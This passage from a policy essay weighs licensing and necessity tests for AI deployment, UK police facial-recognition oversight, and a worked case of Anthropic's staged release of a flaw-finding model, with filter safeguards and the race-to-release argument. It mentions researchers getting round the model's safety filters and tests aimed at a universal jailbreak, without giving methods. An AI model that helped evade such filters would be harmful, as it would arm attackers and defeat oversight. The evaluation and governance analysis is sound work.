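A licensing body solves the problem of timing by reviewing a system before it is deployed. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that high-risk AI be unlawful until its provider has shown that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. The provider would submit a written justification to a public authority before putting the system on the market, and the public could read the justification or a summary of it.

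Malgieri and Pasquale's best argument is that late enforcement can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion app, and later ChatGPT. Many users had come to depend on them and were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that by then it could only choose between two kinds of harm. If the companies had needed permission before release, fewer people would have become attached to a product that might disappear.

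Cost is an obvious objection to licensing. Large developers can pay for lawyers and tests that would bankrupt a small one, so licensing may protect the biggest companies from competition. Malgieri and Pasquale would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for instance systems that affect more than a million people. In an earlier draft, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they were unsure whether the rules should ever reach smaller firms. Starting with the largest companies would spare a small clinic, but it would also exempt a dangerous system from a small company. A better threshold would also depend on how badly the system could hurt someone.

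Delay is harder to deal with. If a licence takes a year, patients wait a year for a useful system, and a developer may have to wait just as long to replace a dangerous model with a safer one. The licensing body could require only a simple notification for changes that only reduce risk. Someone would still have to check that a change adds no new risk, because a new model that cheats less may be easier to trick.

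The third worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing staff misled the agency about a change to the plane's flight control software, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator would depend on developers for evidence in much the same way, so it needs staff who can run their own tests. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence fees could pay for this. But a regulator funded by fees from four or five large developers may be reluctant to upset them, so the law should at least make the fee independent of the result.

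A licence also doesn't automatically show that a deployment is necessary. US regulators can approve a new medicine because it is safe enough and works, even if a safer medicine for the same disease is already on sale. The five requirements Malgieri and Pasquale list could have the same gap, unless the authority reads "appropriateness" to include a comparison with alternatives. Adding that comparison as a sixth requirement would be simpler.

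Licensing seems worth the burden for systems that could kill people or do irreversible damage. For most others, a regulator with the power to demand the record and stop a deployment would probably be enough.

#### The British plan for police biometrics

The UK is now designing a reviewer of this second kind. The government announced a statute on facial recognition and similar technologies in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November. The statute would give the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties, and create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the plan would form part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, and systems would undergo evaluation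 and continuing review.

The Home Office says in its summary that the law will require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This is mainly a test of suitability. If officers believe a wanted man may walk down a street, they have reason to think the cameras could find him, but they haven't shown that they couldn't have found him at home, one of the alternatives in Murray's example.

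The plan may still include a proper necessity test. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan but asked how necessity and proportionality will be measured. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked who will decide whether each technology works and is acceptable, how much of the oversight will be in the statute rather than a code of practice, and whether the new body will have enough resources. The first two questions matter most for less intrusive alternatives. A body that only checks whether officers followed the code can't object if the code allows cameras where a patrol would be enough.

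Who approves each use also matters. According to the civil liberties group Liberty, an officer of at least the rank of superintendent currently does. Liberty wants an independent body to authorise every live deployment. The government's consultation asked whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. The legal reform group JUSTICE proposed a default similar to Malgieri and Pasquale's, under which the police could not use these technologies unless they met statutory criteria, including necessity.

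A superintendent can respond within minutes when a child is missing, but has a reason to favour equipment the force has already bought. Independent approval makes more sense for planned deployments, because there is time to compare the cameras with ordinary police work. In an emergency, a senior officer could approve the use and an outsider could check the record the next day.

The new body could ask a court for an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, although the Home Office describes this as a step for extreme cases. A force that keeps poor records is more likely to need a smaller sanction, such as losing permission for new deployments until its records improve.

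### When a better option appears

An option that fails the test this year may pass it next year. In *Brazil–Tyres*, the lower panel rejected one method of chemical recycling because nobody had yet shown that it was economically viable "under current market conditions". A cheaper process could have changed that conclusion. AI models and their safeguards become cheaper much faster than tyre recycling does, so a deployer should expect to repeat the comparison.

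If the office had to switch to every slightly safer model, officers would always be learning new software, and each new system could have undiscovered faults. A new option should reopen the decision only if it seems likely to cause significantly less harm, and it should replace the old system only once the evidence for it is about as good as the evidence for the old one.

Repeated review also makes an investment riskier. Suppose the office chose B after a proper search and signed a five-year contract with a £600,000 penalty for leaving early. A year later a new system, E, works just as fast for the same annual price and causes 60 fewer wrongful refusals a year. Switching now would prevent 240 wrongful refusals over the remaining four years, at £2,500 each. If E appeared only six months before the contract ended and the penalty were the same, switching would prevent 30, at £20,000 each. The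 office might reasonably switch in the first case and wait in the second.

Because the office knows this in advance, it should negotiate a smaller penalty or a shorter contract, even if the annual price is somewhat higher. Suppliers would be somewhat less certain of their income, and a few might decide not to build a system for such a small market. But a supplier with a safer product could win customers from an established rival without waiting for every contract to expire.

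European environmental law offers a compromise. Large factories must use the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. When the EU publishes new conclusions on these techniques, authorities normally have four years to update each factory's permit and make sure the factory complies. This gives owners time to recover part of their investment, but they can't keep polluting in the old way for as long as the equipment lasts.

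Four years would be far too long for most AI systems. An office can change a filter or a referral rule within days, while replacing a model that hundreds of officers use may take a year. A regulator could set different periods for these two kinds of change, and allow no delay if the existing system turns out to be seriously dangerous.

Deployers will have little reason to look for options that could force them to spend money. They should therefore also have to reopen a decision when a patient, a rival supplier or a staff member proposes a concrete alternative. The same terms should apply as in the original review.

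## A worked case: releasing a model that finds software flaws

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic had to decide several times who could use a model that finds flaws in software. A company can use such a model to repair its own programs, and a criminal can use it to break into someone else's. The main events were:

- On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing.
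- On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable is a model of the same class, but filters pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable without the filters on security work.
- On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's filters. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable came back on 1 July.
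- On 6 October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for three levels of access to its restricted models.
- On 30 November, it announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models.

### What the April release was for

The obvious aim of the April release was to let defenders repair serious flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it similarly, as an attempt "to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes". This aim is an outcome, so it leaves room for options that don't involve Mythos, such as paying human experts to look for flaws. It still needs a deadline and a target level of success.

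The date depends on how soon other models catch up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. On that estimate, defenders had until about November 2026 to use their head start before ordinary progress produced similar models, though that could happen as early as July 2026 or as late as May 2027.

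Success should be measured by how many flaws are repaired. Anthropic announced in April that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until maintainers repair it. A better target would be, for example, that maintainers repair 80% of confirmed serious flaws within 90 days of a report.

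### The five options

| Option | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Only what Anthropic finds by scanning public code itself | Nothing, unless someone steals the model |
| Selected defenders | Full ability for those admitted | Little, unless a member leaks access |
| General release with filters | Mostly the older model's ability on security work | The same, plus whatever gets past the filters |
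| General release without filters | Full ability for everyone | Full ability |
| Downloadable weights | Full ability, even on code that can't leave the building | Full ability, permanently |

The last two options would reach far more defenders than Glasswing did. For example, a small firm that writes software for dentists could scan its own product. But attackers would get the model on the same day, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write and test a fix, and then wait for users to install it. Releasing the model to everyone would therefore cancel the head start it was supposed to give defenders. Both options fail the suitability test, which comes before any comparison with milder options.

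Epoch AI's analysis supports this conclusion. It distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building exploits, but Epoch AI could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws. Attackers need exploits, while defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, so the clearest improvement in an unfiltered release would have mainly benefited attackers. Exploits also help defenders somewhat, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and saves them from chasing false alarms.

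General release with filters has the opposite problem. According to Anthropic, Fable's filters stopped it making any progress on offensive tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. But a request to find a flaw can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, so the filters also block a lot of defensive work. A defender who asks Fable to search for flaws will usually get an answer from Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. Fable can still help programmers write better code, but it adds little to efforts to repair flaws before attackers find them.

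That leaves no release and release to selected defenders.

### Did defenders need Mythos?

Keeping the model inside Anthropic would have been the safest option. Anthropic could still have scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reported the flaws it found. It had already done some of this before April. It could not have scanned the private code of companies such as Apple or Cisco unless they handed it over.

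Anthropic could also have withheld Mythos and given the same partners Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model at the time. It committed up to $100 million in free usage to Glasswing, which would have paid for a lot of work by the older model.

The evidence is mixed on whether the older model would have been enough. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. But the $100 million may explain the increase as much as the model does. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated security skills throughout 2025. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may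 be easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up over earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These results are good evidence of the danger but weaker evidence of what defenders gained.

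Anthropic could have answered the question with a trial that gave ten partners Mythos and ten similar partners Opus 4.6, with the same budget, and counted the serious flaws each group repaired.

Without such a trial, the answer depends on Justice Goldberg's threshold of *significantly* less harm. Giving a hosted model to about 50 known organisations adds some danger, but probably not much, since Anthropic can monitor their use and cut off access. The older model would therefore have been only slightly safer, and it might have been much less useful. Release to selected defenders passes the necessity test in April, though on weaker evidence than the launch announcement suggests.

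#### How many defenders

The facts rule out three of the five options under this aim, and the threshold settles the choice between the other two. The hardest judgement is how many defenders to admit. Each new member can repair more software but might also leak access. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each member has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 2.5% with 50 members and about 39% with 1,000.

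Nobody knows the real figure, and a larger programme could start with stricter checks. Anthropic widened access in early June (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*) and opened it to applications in October. Whether securing another few hundred organisations is worth the extra chance of a leak is a balancing question. The organisations left outside should have a say in it because they are exposed to the attackers too.

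### Many findings and few repairs

By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, some of which it lists in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has analysed the ledger, and Poireault (2026) summarises his results in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger held 5,276 flaws. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, another 4,866 were marked as reported to the maintainers, and 193 had yet to be reported. Only 15 of the fixes had come since early September.

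Those figures leave out a lot. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, or about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported. Neither count includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, and those repairs may be the programme's main benefit. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

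Even 12% is low for a programme whose purpose is repair, and the reason is a shortage of people. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from its open-source scanning and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Checking them takes time, and some are worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, found that of 34 reports he received, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. He had yet to assess the other nine.

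This weakens the case that a wider release would serve the defenders' aim. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, giving everybody a better tool for finding flaws will mostly make the queue longer.

It also points to an option missing from the table, which is to keep the model restricted but spend more on repairs. Anthropic's April commitments included $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in free usage. Free usage costs a developer less than the list price, so the real gap is smaller. Still, paying more people to check reports and write fixes would probably have served the aim better, without giving attackers any more power. Cornelißen's much smaller scanning project checks every finding before reporting it, and by his count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. A small project can pick its targets, so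 Anthropic would struggle to match that rate across 680 projects, but it could come closer.

#### What attackers have used

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity reports that 442 of the 93,450 flaws publicly recorded that year trace back to Anthropic, and that attackers had used only two of the 442. He takes this as a sign that the alarm in April was exaggerated.

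The number fits the opposite view just as well. If defenders hear about a flaw first and repair it, attackers will rarely get to use it, which was the programme's purpose. The number also doesn't show what attackers would have done with Mythos. They might have used it on other flaws, or to build exploits for old ones that many users have never patched.

### When the company has a second aim

If the defenders' aim does not justify Fable's release in June, Anthropic needs another reason. It described the launch as a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many users as possible, as quickly and safely as it could. The benefits are real. Stripe, a payments company, reported that in one day Fable made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

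If the aim is general usefulness, Glasswing reaches far too few people, while a filtered release serves the aim very well. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the filters. An unfiltered release would be slightly more useful and far more dangerous, so it fails the necessity test. Releasing downloadable weights fails for the same reason, except perhaps for users who can't send their data to anyone.

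The strongest alternative to releasing Fable on 9 June was to release it a little later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. It had since doubled the number of people working on them, and an open competition with more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities). But Anthropic released the model even though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards such a jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

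If Anthropic had waited a few weeks for the institute to continue testing, users would have kept using Opus 4.8 for that time. After the release, they lost Fable for almost three weeks in June, which was worse for anyone who had already started to rely on it. More testing could have found the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit, though it would not have removed the risk, since Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the date, but the model's general usefulness alone doesn't explain why the release could not wait.

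Revenue might explain it, since a general release can earn far more than a programme for selected defenders, and earns more the sooner it happens. Revenue is a lawful aim, but like market share it counts for little at the balancing stage. The critic David Karpf argues that Anthropic's moral concerns and its self-interest cannot be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about AI's dangers, but not enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

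Restraint isn't always bad for business. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause in November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price proves very little, but a company that says it can't afford to wait should have to support that claim with evidence.

The two aims should be assessed separately, because a company that merges them can use the hospital's need for protection to justify a product designed mainly for programmers. By September Anthropic was in effect treating the aims separately. It sold Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes.

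### "Rivals will release it anyway"

Developers often defend a risky release by pointing to competitors. Applied to a model like Mythos, the argument is:

1. If one developer holds its model back, a rival will release a similar one within months.
2. Attackers will then have the ability anyway.
3. Holding back therefore prevents almost no harm.
4. It does cost the developer's users something.
5. Holding back is therefore not a less harmful alternative worth adopting.

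Good evidence supports the first premise. Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only a few months behind Mythos Preview on the same scale. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws if they stayed unrepaired for long.

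The third premise doesn't hold, at least for Mythos. Defenders need a few months to repair flaws, and a rival's model can't help anyone exploit a flaw that has already been repaired. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws they repair in that time. The delay was worth a lot if Glasswing's partners have repaired thousands of flaws in their own products, but if the 629 published open-source fixes are most of the total, it was worth much less and the objection is stronger.

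The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. If that is right, one developer's restraint makes a rival's release less likely. A company that cites this influence to justify building powerful models can't deny it when asked to hold one back. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that a company racing to stay in front also encourages others to race on capability.

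Still, influence has limits. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Such an effort would address the objection directly and also help companies that fear antitrust claims, which American customers have already brought.

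#### The November pause and the two-to-three-day estimate

Amodei's November essay announced more than one kind of restraint, and the race objection affects them differently. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

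The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei said the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six weeks of security work could be very useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. To judge the delay by that purpose, a reviewer would need to know what Anthropic fixed in those weeks. If the aim was to postpone dangerous AI, a gain of only three days strongly supports the race objection.

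Lifland's other estimates show that the delay depends heavily on which measure a developer chooses. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration of AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These model results are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a developer who wants to gain time should restrict how it uses new models before it postpones any training run.

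None of these numbers measures the value of the pause on general release, which depends on what attackers could have done with a new model during the pause. The pause moves new models from a filtered release back to selected users, or to nobody, until the filters are better. Anthropic should state what would end it, such as a set number of hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. Otherwise it may end because of commercial pressure. The pause suggests that a short wait was possible in June, although Anthropic may have been in a weaker commercial position then.

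### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have written the race objection into their safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

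All three clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Anthropic used the same reasoning in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, where it argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". It also warned that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

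The reasoning was good on the facts of that dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws that Amazon reported. Amazon's report also demonstrated one exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Withdrawing Fable while Haiku stayed on sale could hardly have stopped an attacker who wanted that exploit. Fable may still have been riskier than Haiku overall, since a better jailbreak might have unlocked abilities that no other public model had.

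#### Everyone can use the same excuse

This reasoning causes problems when several developers apply it to each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies each have a model that would help attackers. The first release would lead to 100 serious attacks a year, and each further release would add five. Each company expects the others to release their models, so it counts only five attacks against its own release. All four release, and there are 115 attacks a year. Together the companies counted only 20 of these, so the other 95 were missing from every company's assessment.

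Part of the answer is to compare a release only with models already public, not with ones a rival is expected to release. The first company would then have to count all 100 attacks and could not use the excuse. Anthropic was in that position in April, when Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, and it restricted the model.

That rule still lets danger increase gradually. Each company could release something only slightly more dangerous than the last public model, and after ten such releases the total danger might be enormous. The framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks has the same weakness. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower score, even if it can do just as much damage. The score is useful for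 deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a release decision also needs a fixed limit on total risk, regardless of what competitors have released.

OpenAI's conditions are a reasonable start, particularly the duty to announce an adjustment. But the company that wants the adjustment also decides whether the conditions are met. An outside reviewer should decide instead, because every developer has an incentive to underrate its rivals' safeguards.

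### What the EU's Code of Practice requires before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect society on a large scale. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused.

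Signatories have to take the following steps for each risk, one of which is help with cyberattacks:

1. Identify and analyse the risk, including through tests of the model.
2. Compare the result with risk levels they defined in advance, and allow a safety margin.
3. Release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. If it isn't, they must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.
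4. Explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the risk is acceptable and what could make that explanation fail.

This is a threshold with a duty to give reasons. Like any threshold, it can rule out all four kinds of release in the table, including release to selected defenders, if each is too dangerous. It also fixes the risk levels before the developer sees the results.

The Code doesn't require a developer to explain why it chose one acceptable release over a safer one. It lists staged access, such as limiting a model to vetted users at first, as a possible safeguard. But if a filtered general release already falls below the ceiling for acceptable risk, a signatory doesn't have to show that limiting access to selected users would have served its aim less well. Amodei's proposals for American legislation have the same gap. He wants the government to be able to block releases that present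 "an unacceptable risk to the public", but that standard doesn't cover a release whose risk is acceptable yet greater than necessary.

The AI Office could close much of this gap by requiring the report to include a short list of the release options the developer considered and its reasons for rejecting the safer ones. Anthropic would then have had to explain why users needed Fable 5 on 9 June, before the AI Security Institute had finished trying to break the model's filters.
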